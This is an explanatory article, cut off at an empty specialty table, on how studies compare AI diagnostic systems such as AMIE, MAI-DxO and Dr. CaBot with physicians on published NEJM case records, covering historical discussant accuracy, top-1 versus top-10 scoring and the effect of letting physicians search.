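# Physician comparison arms in studies of AI diagnosis on published case records

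## Case records and the purpose of a physician comparison

Studies of AI diagnosis often use cases published in medical journals. Researchers give an AI system the write-up of a real hospital patient, cut off before the diagnosis, and ask what the patient had. Many also give the same cases to doctors. Those doctors, together with the rules they work under, make up the study's physician comparison arm. When researchers report that a diagnostic system such as Google's AMIE or Microsoft's MAI-DxO did better than physicians, the physicians' score comes from this arm.

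The best-known source of such cases is the Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital, which the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) has published for about a century. Each record is a written account of a clinicopathological conference (CPC), a teaching session in which a physician reasons aloud about a real patient before colleagues reveal the confirmed diagnosis.

### From the presentation to the answer

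Richard Cabot, an internist at the hospital, and James Homer Wright, its first full-time pathologist, started the conferences in 1910 with the cases of patients who had died. According to the Russell Museum (2025), each Thursday at noon an expert worked through the history on stage while the audience questioned him, then committed to a diagnosis. The autopsy then showed whether he was right. The museum dates the printed series in the journal to 1923, but Massachusetts General Hospital's *History of the MGH Case Records* gives 1924.

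The order of events is still much the same. Caruso's *An AI System With Detailed Diagnostic Reasoning Makes Its Case* describes how the patient's doctors present the case and an invited expert who had no part in it, the discussant, then explains step by step what the illness could be, using only the medical history and preliminary test results. The result is a differential diagnosis, a list of the diseases that could explain the findings, usually in order of likelihood. According to the medical magazine Proto (2022), at the end of the session the discussant names the most likely disease and the test that would confirm it, and then the pathologist who read the biopsy, or the radiologist who read the decisive scan, gives the real diagnosis.

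In one published case, a 76-year-old woman had abdominal pain, constipation, weight loss, disorientation and suicidal thoughts. She had a history of domestic abuse, and her doctors diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder. Anti-anxiety medication helped, but nobody could explain the abdominal pain. Then a urine test showed high levels of porphyrins, chemicals the body makes while producing hemoglobin, and her doctors treated her for four days for acute intermittent porphyria, a rare inherited disorder.

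Anyone who builds a differential from that record will put porphyria near the top, because it explains the pain, the confusion and the urine test. A careful list will also include lead poisoning, which explains the same findings because lead disrupts the same chemical pathway. The two can be distinguished by the fact that the woman's daughter, who lived in India, had been supplying her with dietary supplements that probably included traditional Ayurvedic medicines, which often contain lead. A blood test found lead at more than 20 times the normal level. Proto recounts that the pain had gone six weeks after treatment to remove the metal.

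Discussants do not always produce a simple list of possible diagnoses. In a case that NEJM published in October 2025, the patient had a blood clot, a strange bridge of soft tissue on his scan and bacteria in his blood. The discussant, Gurpreet Dhaliwal of the University of California, San Francisco, found no single disease that convincingly explained all of these findings, so he worked out how one problem could have led to the next. After his differential, the journal printed another from Dr. CaBot, an AI system that researchers at Harvard Medical School built to imitate a discussant.

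Clinicopathological conferences (CPCs) are useful for testing AI because they end with an autopsy, a biopsy, a culture or a blood level, which gives researchers an answer to mark against. An ordinary clinic chart ends with whatever the doctor believed, and often nobody checks. The printed CPC record starts with the "Presentation of Case", followed by the discussant's "Differential Diagnosis" and then the further tests and final diagnosis, so a researcher can provide the first part and withhold the rest. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Dr. CaBot, collected 7,102 CPCs going back to 1923 and describes the series as the long-standing gold standard for judging the differentials that AI systems produce. One drawback is that the answers are in print, so a model may have been trained on them. Buckley and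 colleagues found similar performance on cases too recent to have been in the training data, which reduces this concern for the models they tested.

### Which patients become cases

Cases in the series are chosen for their educational value, and the series was not designed to test doctors or software. Its editor, Eric Rosenberg, meets his five deputies once a week to choose a case, and Proto quotes his criterion that each must offer "a fundamentally significant educational opportunity." About 40 appear each year. The Russell Museum lists the kinds of cases selected: an unusual disease that looks like a common one, such as seizures caused by a parasitic worm in the brain; an odd infection in a college student who had taken up taxidermy; and the first mpox case identified in the United States in the 2022 outbreak. Many of the patients have what doctors call zebras, conditions so rare that few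 physicians will ever see one.

The teaching purpose also affects what counts as a good performance. Benjamin Castleman, who co-edited a collection of the cases in 1960, wrote there that a logical and instructive analysis mattered more than reaching the correct diagnosis. He thought that if the true answer was almost unattainable and the discussant dealt well with the practical problems, "it doesn't matter if the answer is wrong." An accuracy score therefore leaves out most of what he wanted from a discussant.

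Some records pose no diagnostic question. In 2002 Nancy Lee Harris, then the editor, added cases about treatment, in which the discussant knows the diagnosis from the start. A later record deals with the surgical separation of conjoined twins. Researchers therefore have to exclude records that don't test diagnosis. Of the 409 CPCs published between January 2015 and February 2025, Buckley and colleagues kept the 377 that had a differential diagnosis section.

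The patients are real, but Buckley and colleagues describe the records as "highly curated and information dense." Their lead researcher, Arjun Manrai, told Caruso that the cases are full of distractions and red herrings, and Proto (2023) compares the way they release information to a mystery novel. Susan Mattern read 100 recent cases as literature. Her talk *Structure and Meaning in the "Cabot Cases" of the New England Journal of Medicine* describes idealized patients and a heroic hospital that rescues them from the incompetence of other hospitals. The writers already know the diagnosis when they write up a case. The false trails probably make the case harder to diagnose than the raw chart would be, but the removal of irrelevant detail probably makes it easier.

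Buckley and colleagues measured how much the gathered findings contribute. They divided each presentation into successive events, about eight per case, and gave them to AI models one at a time. After the first event, OpenAI's o3 model had the right diagnosis somewhere on its list in 27% of cases. By the fifth, its accuracy had risen by 28 percentage points. So a good part of the score depends on work that other doctors had already done by examining the patient and ordering the tests. But in a separate test, when they deleted the normal findings that a doctor has to look for, such as the absence of swollen lymph nodes, the share of cases with the right diagnosis in first place fell by only about 2 to 3%.

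We should expect physicians to score low on these cases, because the editors picked them to challenge experienced doctors. A general physician who spends the week on blood pressure, back pain and chest infections may never have seen the disease in question. The same physician could miss most of a set of CPCs and still diagnose nearly all of their own patients correctly. The score can't show whether they do, because the sample doesn't include those patients.

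Habits that serve physicians well in clinic may even hurt their scores on Case Records. The common explanation is a sensible first guess for an ordinary patient, but it is quite often wrong in a Case Record, so a physician who relies on the odds seen in clinic will lose points. A language model may have been trained on thousands of these records, in which case it will have learned to favor rare diagnoses.

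The sample also has no healthy people. Proto mentions one record in the series that ended without a diagnosis, and that patient was gravely ill with a disease no one had yet described, now known as TEMPI syndrome. Because every patient is ill, no one can make the mistake of diagnosing disease in a healthy person. To measure false alarms, researchers need to count how many patients without a disease are diagnosed with it anyway. A system that suggested a rare lymphoma for every tired patient would seem good at catching rare diseases on case records. In a general practice, it would send many people for biopsies they didn't need, and its CPC score would not reveal that risk.

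### Top-1 and top-10 accuracy

Because the answer to a case is a list of diagnoses, researchers have to decide what counts as correct. Two common measures are top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the confirmed diagnosis is first on the list, and top-10 accuracy, the share in which it is among the first ten.

Suppose, to invent an example, that a physician reads the record of the 76-year-old woman and writes down acute intermittent porphyria, colon cancer, lead poisoning and hypothyroidism, in that order. The confirmed diagnosis is third. The list fails on top-1 and succeeds on top-10. Now give the physician three more cases, and say the right answer comes first in one, seventh in another and nowhere in the last. Across the four cases:

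- top-1 accuracy is 1 in 4, or 25%
- top-10 accuracy is 3 in 4, or 75%

Top-1 and top-10 accuracy both describe the same diagnostic work. Roughly, top-10 accuracy measures whether the diagnostician thought of the disease at all, and top-1 accuracy measures whether they ranked it first. Top-10 accuracy does not penalize wrong entries, though in a hospital each one might lead to another test.

The gap between naming a diagnosis and ranking it first also appears with real patients. Buckley and colleagues ran Dr. CaBot on referral letters for 72 people whose doctors had been unable to diagnose them. In 46 cases (64%), it named the specific disease or gene that specialists later confirmed or proposed, and in 35 (49%) it ranked that answer first. A comparison with physicians is meaningless unless both are scored on the same measure.

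### What a human score is for

CNA's *Dr ChatGPT is getting remarkably good at diagnosing health problems*, a commentary by a medical educator, cites a score of 78% for OpenAI's o1 model on complex NEJM cases. That score would be weak if capable doctors got 95% on the same cases, but remarkable if they got 30%. The percentage alone isn't enough to judge the model because it depends as much on the cases as on the model, and choosing easier cases would raise it. Yet physician comparisons are often missing. Buckley and colleagues, for example, list among their limitations that several tasks in their own benchmark have no large human baseline.

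A human score can do three different jobs, though, and much of the argument about AI and doctors comes from taking one for another.

The most modest purpose of a human comparison is to show how hard the cases are, and almost any sizable group of people will do. NEJM runs an online quiz in which readers see the facts of a forthcoming case and choose among six diagnoses. Litwin and Parente (2026), in *Performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet Compared to Human Readers*, used 20 of these case challenges. The share of readers who chose correctly ranged from 9% on the hardest case to 63% on the easiest. Guessing would get about 17%, so readers apparently did worse than chance on the hardest case because a wrong answer misled them. The model, which is now old, was right about half the time and did better on the cases that readers also found easier. Reader scores are therefore a useful measure of difficulty,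 but they are a poor substitute for physicians' scores because anyone who visits the website can vote. Litwin and Parente say that research comparing AI with licensed physicians is still needed.

A human score can also show whether AI outperforms a physician's unaided knowledge. This is a reasonable question, and to isolate that knowledge, the physicians have to work from the case alone, without books, search, colleagues or AI. The prominent example is the MAI-DxO study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, in which Microsoft's researchers turned 304 CPCs into cases that reveal a finding only when the diagnostician asks for it. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) object in *AI vs doctors* that the physicians in that study had restricted access to textbooks and colleagues, which are core resources of medical practice. They are right about the restriction, which limits the result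 to unaided knowledge but doesn't make it wrong.

Readers usually take away a bigger claim, that AI beats care as patients actually receive it. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing Than Real Doctors* (2026) covers the MAI-DxO work, by then peer-reviewed, under a title of that kind. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) at least keeps the word "simulated" next to its figure of 83%. To test the bigger claim, researchers would have to let physicians work as they normally do, with references, consultants and time to reconsider. They would probably also have to assess more than the final diagnosis. David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System, made this point about a different study in KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors at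 diagnosing patients* (2026), saying that real clinical medicine isn't necessarily about reaching a tricky final diagnosis and that its outcomes are subtler and more varied.

Case records have a problem as evidence for that claim, because the diagnosis used as the correct answer comes from the care the patient received. *Case 4-2019* (Shields, Scheid and colleagues, 2019) describes an 18-year-old athlete with abdominal pain and bleeding from the bowel. Doctors at three hospitals had failed to find the cause. Physicians eventually removed a toothpick with an endoscope, as Live Science reported. It had gone through the wall of his intestine and into an artery, and he needed emergency surgery for the bleeding. When questioned, he remembered a sandwich he had eaten a few weeks before, according to the Advisory Board (2019). Ordinary care was slow and nearly too late here, but it found the cause,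 as it must have in almost every record that ends with a confirmed diagnosis in a living patient. An AI system can therefore hardly be more accurate in such a case than the whole course of care. It could do better by reaching the diagnosis sooner, with fewer tests or with less harm, but a score for the final diagnosis doesn't measure those improvements.

Which of these purposes a physician arm can serve depends on how researchers design it. They choose whether to recruit generalists or specialists matched to each case, what resources the physicians may consult, and how much time they get. They also decide whether to provide the full write-up or release findings only on request, how to grade the answers, and who grades them. They choose how many physicians work on how many cases, and whether to give physicians the same cases as the AI or take the physician score from an earlier study.

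## How often the expert discussants were right

Every diagnostic Case Record includes a diagnosis by a physician discussant, based on the same presentation that researchers later give to an AI system, so discussants should be an obvious human standard for these cases. But few people have counted how often discussants were right, and the published figures range from about 40% to 98%. Much of that spread probably comes from differences in how people counted.

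### The INTERNIST-1 comparison

In the 1970s Harry Pople, a computer scientist, and Jack Myers, a clinician, built the diagnostic program INTERNIST-1 at the University of Pittsburgh. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) tested it on 19 Case Records in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*. They compared its diagnoses with those of the discussants and the hospital doctors who had treated the patients.

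The program held profiles of about 500 diseases, each listing the findings that can occur in that disease. Each finding had one number for how strongly it suggests the disease and another for how often patients with the disease have it. A separate number recorded how important it was to explain the finding in any patient. To score a disease, the program added points for the patient's findings that the disease explained. It subtracted points for expected findings that the patient lacked and for findings that the disease left unexplained. In the profile of alcoholic hepatitis, for example, reddened palms were worth 4 points, and Mallory bodies, a kind of protein clump in liver cells, were worth 20. If the patient had no fever, the disease lost 15 points, because most people with alcoholic hepatitis have a fever.

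The program accepted a disease if it had no rival explanation for the same findings or was at least 90 points ahead of the nearest one. It then set aside the findings that this disease explained and started again on the rest, so it could diagnose several diseases in one patient. If its lead was smaller, the program requested more findings, and when it had no useful questions left, it printed a ranked list.

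Miller and colleagues began with the first 42 records of 1969, a year whose cases they had never run through the program. They kept the 19 in which every major diagnosis was already in the program's knowledge base, so it had a profile of every disease it needed to find. They thought the diseases they left out were no rarer or more complex than those they kept, so the selection probably didn't make the set easier for doctors.

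The 19 patients had 43 major diagnoses between them. A diagnosis counted as correct if the doctor or program stated it outright or ranked it first on an unresolved list. Diagnoses ranked second did not count, so this measure is closer to top-1 than to top-10 accuracy.

| | INTERNIST-1 | Treating doctors | Discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, stated outright | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, first on an unresolved list | 8 | 5 | 6 |
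| Total correct, of 43 | 25 (58%) | 28 (65%) | 35 (81%) |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses named | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The discussants clearly did best, but their 81% is the share of diagnoses they got right, not the share of cases. With more than two diagnoses per patient, a discussant can find most of them and still give an incomplete answer. If the eight missed diagnoses were in eight different cases, the discussants found everything in only 11 of the 19 (58%). The share of complete answers would be much higher if the misses were all in two or three unusually complicated patients.

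The discussants correctly identified more diseases than the program did, but they also named 13 that the patients didn't have, more than one for every three they got right. They stated 11 of those 13 outright, whereas the program stated only 5 of its 11 wrong diagnoses outright.

The discussants were right more often than the doctors who had treated the patients. Expertise may explain some of the gap, but the discussants also had an orderly record and knew that someone had thought the case worth a conference, while the treating doctors had to decide on a diagnosis on the ward. The editors may also prefer cases that puzzled the treating doctors, and that selection would lower those doctors' scores.

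Miller and colleagues did not think their program was ready for clinical use, and they warned against using CPCs to validate a program for that purpose. Nineteen cases are also too few to support much of a conclusion about discussants in general.

### Three years of conferences

In a Yale medical thesis, *An analysis of diagnostic reasoning in clinico-pathological conferences*, Niebyl (1967) rated the discussants in 345 conferences at Massachusetts General Hospital. These were all the conferences the hospital published in 1922, 1942 and 1962, except five from 1922 that had no pathological answer to compare with.

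She rated a discussant correct only if all his major diagnoses were right. She rated him partly correct if only some of them were right, or if he named the right kind of disease but in the wrong place.

| Year | Conferences | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 154 | 110 (71%) | 25 (16%) | 19 (12%) |
| 1942 | 105 | 43 (41%) | 19 (18%) | 43 (41%) |
| 1962 | 86 | 36 (42%) | 23 (27%) | 27 (31%) |

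In 1962, expert discussants were fully right in fewer than half the cases and wrong in almost a third. Massachusetts General Hospital describes its guest physicians as "frequently correct" and wrong only "on occasion", which is more favorable than the 1962 results.

The discussants had an easier job in 1922, although their result that year looks better. Richard Cabot, Hugh Cabot and Edward Young handled most of the cases, and in many of them the discussant learned the surgical findings partway through the discussion. Niebyl also thought some of the cases would have seemed straightforward by the 1960s. By 1942 nearly every case had a different discussant, and the conference had become more of a test. The later years are therefore a better guide to how a discussant does without help.

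Niebyl also suggested that the decline might have happened because discussants had come to rely on tests. Among the heart and lung cases of 1962, they were right in 8 of the 16 where they relied mainly on the history and physical examination, but in only 2 of the 12 where they relied mainly on X-rays or laboratory results. These numbers are small, and the causation could easily run the other way, since a discussant is likely to rely on laboratory results when the patient's history doesn't suggest a diagnosis.

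The difficulty of the cases probably matters more. Niebyl cites a Danish study of 1,000 autopsies in which the clinical diagnosis of the main disease had been correct 79.7% of the time. Ordinary hospital doctors, whose patients had not been chosen for their teaching value, were right nearly twice as often as the invited experts of 1962. Easier cases are a more plausible explanation for that gap than greater skill.

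It also matters how the discussants went wrong. Niebyl examined the 97 heart and lung cases from her three years in more detail. The discussants were fully right in 48 of them, and she sorted the other 49 by type of error:

- In 14, the discussant never mentioned the right disease. One patient had a thyroid nodule and worsening breathlessness, and the discussant diagnosed a thyroid cancer that had spread to the lungs. The patient actually had a scarring disease of the lungs, which the discussant had not brought up.
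- In 10, he mentioned the right disease and ruled it out. One discussant dismissed tuberculosis because repeated skin tests were negative, but the patient had it in the lungs, intestines, liver and spleen.
- In 22, he discussed the possible diseases but could not settle on the right one.
- In 3, he got it right and then added a disease that the patient didn't have.

The discussants therefore either gave the right diagnosis or kept it as a possibility in about 73 of the 97 cases (75%), although they were fully right in only 49%. The difference between these figures is only roughly comparable to the gap between top-10 and top-1 accuracy, because some patients had several diagnoses and nobody asked the discussants for a list of ten. Still, comparing an AI system's top-10 score with the discussants' final answers would give the AI a large advantage.

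Niebyl thought a computer with a large memory could remind physicians of diseases they had overlooked. She doubted that it would help much when they had considered the right diseases but lacked the evidence to choose among them.

Her figures and those from INTERNIST-1 are also closer than 42% and 81% suggest. Miller and colleagues credited each correct diagnosis individually and counted the wrong ones separately. Niebyl would have scored an otherwise correct answer as partly correct if it included a wrong extra diagnosis. If the 13 wrong diagnoses from 1969 were spread over many of the 19 cases, the share of fully correct answers that year could also have been low under her rule.

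### The figure of 98%

A more recent analysis, published in 2016, put diagnostic accuracy much higher, at 98% across 50 CPCs, or one missed diagnosis.

The paper mainly examined how discussants reason. It concluded that they draw up an exhaustive differential diagnosis and then judge each disease by how well it fits the findings, without calculating probabilities. The accuracy figure supports the idea that this method works. But the abstract doesn't say how the 50 conferences were chosen or what counted as a correct answer, and the figure means little without that information.

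The records in the paper's reference list date from 2013 to 2015, and one of them concerns a man injured by a bomb at the Boston Marathon, where the cause of the injuries was obvious without a discussant. The 98% is less impressive if the 50 cases included a number of easy ones like this than if the author excluded them.

The definition of a correct answer could matter even more. If a discussant counts as correct whenever the true disease appears anywhere in an exhaustive differential, Niebyl's heart and lung discussants would have scored 83 out of 97, or 86%, because they failed to mention the disease in only 14 cases. With better imaging and some modern knowledge, a score of 98% under that rule would not seem so strange. But if the 98% measures how often a discussant picks the right disease, it is hard to believe without seeing the count.

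*An analysis of the published Massachusetts General Hospital case records (1994-2004)*, a letter by Falagas, Fragoulis and Kopterides (2005), covers a longer run of modern cases. PubMed indexes it under lymphoma, tuberculosis, disease management and hospital statistics, but not under diagnostic error, so it seems to deal more with what was in the records than with how well the discussants did.

### The discussant's working conditions

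A discussant doesn't work like a physician whom researchers recruit for an afternoon, and most of the differences help the discussant.

Discussants have had different amounts of time to prepare. Richard Cabot chose the early cases and then discussed them himself, often without preparation, according to Proto. Later discussants have had more time. Niebyl assumed that the discussants she studied had had time to consider many possibilities, and she was surprised at how often they still missed the right one. Today's discussants prepare a talk, and some bring figures and tables.

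Discussants can also consult the medical literature, which their published discussions cite as a journal article would. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) used the citations in 937 records to build a test of literature search in *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases*, another title for the Dr. CaBot paper. A discussant who half remembers a rare syndrome can look it up and compare the patient with published cases before presenting.

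The conference itself also gave discussants hints. Niebyl points out that her discussants knew the patient had died or had gone to surgery. They could also have noticed that between 96% and 99% of the cases in her three years involved a lesion that a pathologist could see by eye or under a microscope. A discussant deciding between a small tumor and a chemical disturbance that leaves no trace in the tissue could have chosen the tumor without looking at another test result, because the conference almost never featured the alternative.

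The invitation may also give the discussant a hint about the diagnosis. A rheumatologist asked to discuss a patient with fever and a rash may reasonably suspect a rheumatic disease. Even when the organizers try to avoid such hints, a specialist whose field happens to match the case will know the rare diseases in that field far better than a general physician would.

Some discussants already know the diagnosis, and not only in cases about treatment. Buckley and colleagues also had to screen for discussants who knew the diagnosis or had helped care for the patient.

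The printed text has a further weakness as evidence. Buckley and colleagues describe discussants as giving their differential first in a live presentation and then in writing. The journal used to print the discussion word for word but no longer does, according to the Russell Museum's *Shop talk heard ’round the World*. A modern discussant therefore writes the published version after the pathologist has announced the diagnosis. Even if they keep the same answer, it would be natural for them to give a little more space to the correct disease and sound a bit less sure about the others.

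People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how likely they would have been to predict it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Dawson, Arkes and colleagues (1988) looked for this bias among 160 physicians and trainees at four CPCs. They had half of the audience estimate the probabilities of five possible diagnoses before hearing the correct one. They were concerned with what the audience learns, but a discussant who writes after the conference is exposed to the same bias.

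The discussant's job is also harder because they can't examine the patient, ask another question or order a test, and they have to commit to an answer in front of colleagues. Christopher Crenner, a historian of medicine and biographer of Cabot, told Proto (2011) that the conferences were dramatic because participants risked being wrong in public, and sometimes were. Cabot once admitted that he hadn't thought of rheumatic pneumonia, which a student had suggested and the autopsy confirmed. Arnold Relman, the longtime editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, also hadn't thought of the right disease when he made a misdiagnosis that the journal published in 1978.

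Discussants may also miss some diagnoses because they are teaching an audience, which an AI system producing a ranked list doesn't have to do. Castleman excused a wrong answer only in rare cases, but a discussant who shares his priorities might spend twenty minutes on the common, treatable diseases that the audience will see again, and give less thought to an exotic one that turns out to be the correct diagnosis.

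Even the pathologist's answer can be disputed. In a 1922 conference, the pathologist found a single tuberculous nodule in the brain and no meningitis. The clinician insisted that the patient must also have had tuberculous meningitis, because he did not think the nodule explained the abnormal spinal fluid. A grader would still have to mark him wrong on that point.

On balance, these conditions probably favor the discussant over a physician working unassisted, and by a wide margin if the case falls within the discussant's specialty. A low score like Niebyl's is therefore more striking, because the discussants of 1942 and 1962 had many of these advantages and still often missed the diagnosis.

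### Dr. CaBot against the published discussants

Buckley and colleagues made the most direct recent comparison between an AI system and the discussants, but it was a comparison of their writing. They used 27 cases from 2023 to early 2025. For each case they reviewed, five internal medicine physicians (two attendings and three residents) read the discussant's published differential and one by the AI system, Dr. CaBot, and had to say which one the AI had written. They were correct in 16 of 62 trials (26%).

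The readers did worse than random guessing, which would have been right about half the time. They could apparently see some difference between the texts but tended to draw the wrong conclusion from it. To disguise Dr. CaBot's writing, the researchers gave it two human discussions of similar cases to imitate and told it to avoid bullet points and closing summaries.

The 62 trials are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they came from only 31 readings, each of a pair of texts. Two physicians reviewed four of the cases, and one physician reviewed each of the rest. A physician who mistakes the AI's text for the human's will also mistake the human's for the AI's, so one mistake counts twice. The published confidence interval of 17% to 38% is therefore probably too narrow, although 26% would still be surprisingly low if the physicians were guessing.

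For 22 of the cases, the physicians also scored both texts from 1 to 5 on overall quality, justification of the diagnosis, citation quality and how well they would engage a learner. They rated Dr. CaBot more favorably across these measures. Dr. CaBot could search an index of medical abstracts up to 25 times per case, which helped with the citations.

The ratings measure the quality of an argument, which Castleman cared about, but not whether its diagnosis is correct. An argument for lymphoma can be clear, well-referenced and engaging even when the patient has tuberculosis. So the ratings don't show whether Dr. CaBot or the discussant more often named the right disease.

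The list of cases that Buckley and colleagues excluded affects what the comparison means. They left out any case where:

- the case was about management
- the discussant knew the final diagnosis
- the discussant had taken part in the patient's care
- the discussant used information from outside the case presentation, such as further test results
- the discussant presented figures or tables

They also removed nine cases used to develop the system. Most of these exclusions make the comparison fairer, because Dr. CaBot had no inside knowledge. The rule about figures and tables may have been necessary, since a table in only one of the texts could reveal its source. But it could also have removed some of the discussants who had prepared their presentations most carefully, making the rest easier to beat on quality.

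The paper also uses the phrase "discussant-level" accuracy, but the main text doesn't report how many discussants reached the right diagnosis on the same cases, which would be needed to support the phrase. Its human accuracy figures come from 20 internists in an earlier study, who were not discussants. Until that count is published, the phrase is best read as a description of how the system performs the discussant's role.

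### Discussants as a standard

No large modern count of discussants' accuracy appears to exist. Niebyl's count stops at 1962, the INTERNIST-1 comparison covers 19 cases from 1969, and the 98% figure is given without the rules needed to check it. So there is no reliable figure to support a claim that an AI system diagnoses Case Records better or worse than the expert discussants.

The case for using discussants as a standard is stronger for reasoning. Buckley and colleagues do this in one of their benchmark tasks. They extract from the published discussion each disease the expert considered, along with the evidence for or against it, then measure how much of this an AI model reproduces and how much of the model's own reasoning matches the expert's. Because the discussant's reasoning serves as the answer key, a model's score goes down if it makes a sound argument that the discussant didn't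 think of.

A modern count of how often the discussants were right wouldn't be very hard to produce. All 377 of the recent diagnostic records that Buckley and colleagues used contain the discussant's differential. To score Dr. CaBot, which also writes in prose, they had one language model extract up to ten diagnoses from its text and another check them against the final diagnosis. The same procedure would work on the human discussions, after removing the cases in which the discussant knew the answer or had extra information. Physicians would need to check a sample, since the grading model agreed with human graders only 86% of the time.

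The resulting score would be a demanding standard for an AI system to beat, because it would reflect the performance of an expert who had time, a library and perhaps a few hints, and who wrote the final version after hearing the answer. The hospital could remove the advantage of hindsight by asking discussants to hand in a ranked list of diagnoses before the conference begins, which would take them a few minutes.

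## The AMIE study: internists before and after using search

In Google's AMIE study, 20 internists first listed possible diagnoses for a set of Case Records from memory, without the library and preparation time that a discussant has. They could then look things up or use an AI model and try again. Comparing their answers before and after searching gives an idea of how far an unassisted score understates what physicians can do with a search engine.

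McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2023) first reported the study in a preprint, *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, where they called the system an "LLM for DDx" (large language model for differential diagnosis). McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) published the peer-reviewed version in *Nature* with the same title and headline figures, but by then they called the system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer). Google uses that name for a line of research systems, including a better-known one that interviews patients by text chat. Karthikesalingam and Natarajan (2024), in a blog post titled *AMIE*, describe the model tested on the Case Records as "an earlier iteration" of that system.

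The journal article is a better source for the figures than the blog post. The blog post appears to give physicians who used search an accuracy of 5.45%, but in the article 5.45 is the result of a significance test, and those physicians scored 44.4%. The number of cases also differs, though harmlessly. The article gives 302, but excluding 23 cases from the initial 326, as it describes, leaves 303, the number in the blog post. This probably explains why a few percentages in the article differ by a tenth of a point between the text and the tables.

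### The model and the cases

The model was a version of PaLM 2, Google's general-purpose language model at the time, with extra training on medical exam questions, summaries of patient records and conversations between clinicians and patients. Its prompt contained the text of a case and an instruction to list the ten most likely diagnoses.

The extra training included no NEJM cases, but PaLM 2's earlier training text could have included some from the internet. McDuff and colleagues therefore separately analyzed 56 cases that didn't overlap with that text. The model's top ten diagnoses included the right one in 55.4% of these cases, compared with 59.1% overall, and its first diagnosis was right more often (35.4% compared with 29.2%). Memorized answers don't seem to explain much of its score.

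The cases dated from June 2013 to August 2023, and the researchers left out those about treatment. Just over half (159) were in internal medicine, 42 were in neurology, 33 in pediatrics, 10 in psychiatry, and the rest in other fields. So nearly half of the internists' cases involved patients whom another kind of doctor would normally see.

### Two lists from each physician

All 20 physicians were US board-certified internists with 3 to 32 years of experience (median 9). The researchers paired physicians with similar experience and gave each of the ten pairs about 30 cases.

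Physicians worked in pairs. Both read the same case and, without books or the internet, each listed three to ten diagnoses. Each then wrote a second list, one with the help of search engines and any other references, the other with the AI model and the option to use those same references. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of help, so the two could swap roles on the next case.

The same 20 physicians supplied the results for both conditions, on different cases. Differences in their diagnostic skill therefore shouldn't favor either condition much over 302 cases.

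Searching was optional. The physicians used UpToDate, a subscription reference for clinicians, in 34% of the search tasks, Google in 30% and PubMed, an index of medical papers, in 22%. The result therefore describes physicians who could search, some of whom may not have done so on a given case. Physicians who had the model used other tools in less than 5% of tasks.

The model was also easier to start using. Its chat window already contained the case text and a suggested first question, which asked for the ten most likely diagnoses with reasons. A physician using Google had to decide what to type. In interviews afterward, physicians said search became difficult when they didn't know how to begin or narrow a query. Many Case Records would leave a reader in that position, because symptoms such as fever, weight loss and a rash fit hundreds of diseases.

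### The specialists only graded

Nineteen specialists also took part as graders, and the study did not compare their diagnoses with the model's. Each case went to one specialist in the relevant field, who read the full record, including the discussant's reasoning and the final diagnosis. The specialist then graded five lists, two from each physician and one from the model, without knowing where they came from.

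The specialists wrote their own differentials, with five to ten diagnoses per case, but only after reading the answer. They used them to judge whether the other lists were sensible and complete. The specialists' lists therefore can't show how often a neurologist would have solved the neurology cases.

The article's abstract ends with the hope that AMIE could widen access to "specialist-level expertise." That may be right, but the study has no specialist score to support it because its physician arm consists entirely of generalists.

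### How much search narrowed the gap

| | Right diagnosis first (top-1) | Right diagnosis in the list (top-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, first list, both conditions | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Physicians after search | 24.3% | 44.4% |
| Physicians after using the model | 25.2% | 51.7% |
| Model alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

The usual headline compares the model's 59.1% with the 33.6% scored by unaided physicians, a lead of about 25 points. The model's lead was about 15 points over physicians who could search, and who therefore had some of the tools they would have at work. The model had no search in either comparison.

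The second attempt with search explains only part of that narrowing. The 33.6% is an average over both conditions, and the first lists in the search condition happened to be better than average, at 36.1%. The model led the internists in that condition by 23 points before they used search and 15 after, so the second attempt narrowed the lead by about 8 points. The other 2 or 3 points come from using the average of both conditions as the starting point.

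After searching, physicians added the right diagnosis to their lists in 37 cases and dropped it in 12. The net gain was 25 cases out of 302, or 8.3 percentage points.

The article doesn't directly state the starting point for the physicians who used the model, but the same arithmetic gives it. They gained 73 cases and lost 11, a net gain of 62, or 20.5 percentage points. They finished at 51.7%, so they must have started at about 31.1%. The graders' separate quality score shows a similar gap between the two groups' first lists, with 37% getting the top mark in the search condition and 29% in the model condition.

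Physicians' scores improved about 12 points more with the model than with search. The final scores differed by only 7 points because physicians in the model condition started about 5 points lower, apparently by chance in how cases were assigned. Physicians corrected about one in five of their initial misses with search and about one in three with the model.

The model's lead shrinks by a much larger proportion on top-1 accuracy, from 13 percentage points over unassisted physicians to 5 points, or about 15 cases, over physicians who had searched. Its lead ranges from 5 to 25 points, depending on the accuracy measure and on whether the physicians could use search.

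Search may help more with ranking because it lets a physician check a suspicion. A doctor who half suspects a rare vasculitis can read how it usually presents, see that the kidney findings match and move it to the top of the list. When physicians had the right diagnosis on their list, they put it first a little under half the time before any help and about 55% of the time after search. The model mostly made lists more complete. Top-10 accuracy was much higher with the model than with search, but top-1 accuracy was nearly the same.

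Differences in list length could also affect top-10 accuracy. The physicians' first lists had a median of six diagnoses, rising to seven with search and eight with the model, while the model was prompted for ten. McDuff and colleagues cut the model's lists to the length of the physicians' lists and still got 59.4%, so they concluded that the longer lists gave it no advantage. But the full lists scored 59.1%, and shortening a list can't add correct answers. The higher figure may come from the automated grading that they ran alongside the specialists' grading. The model also led in top-1 accuracy, which list length doesn't affect.

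### Results by specialty

The figures below are all top-10 accuracy. The first lists again come from both conditions.

| Cases | First list | After search | After using the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
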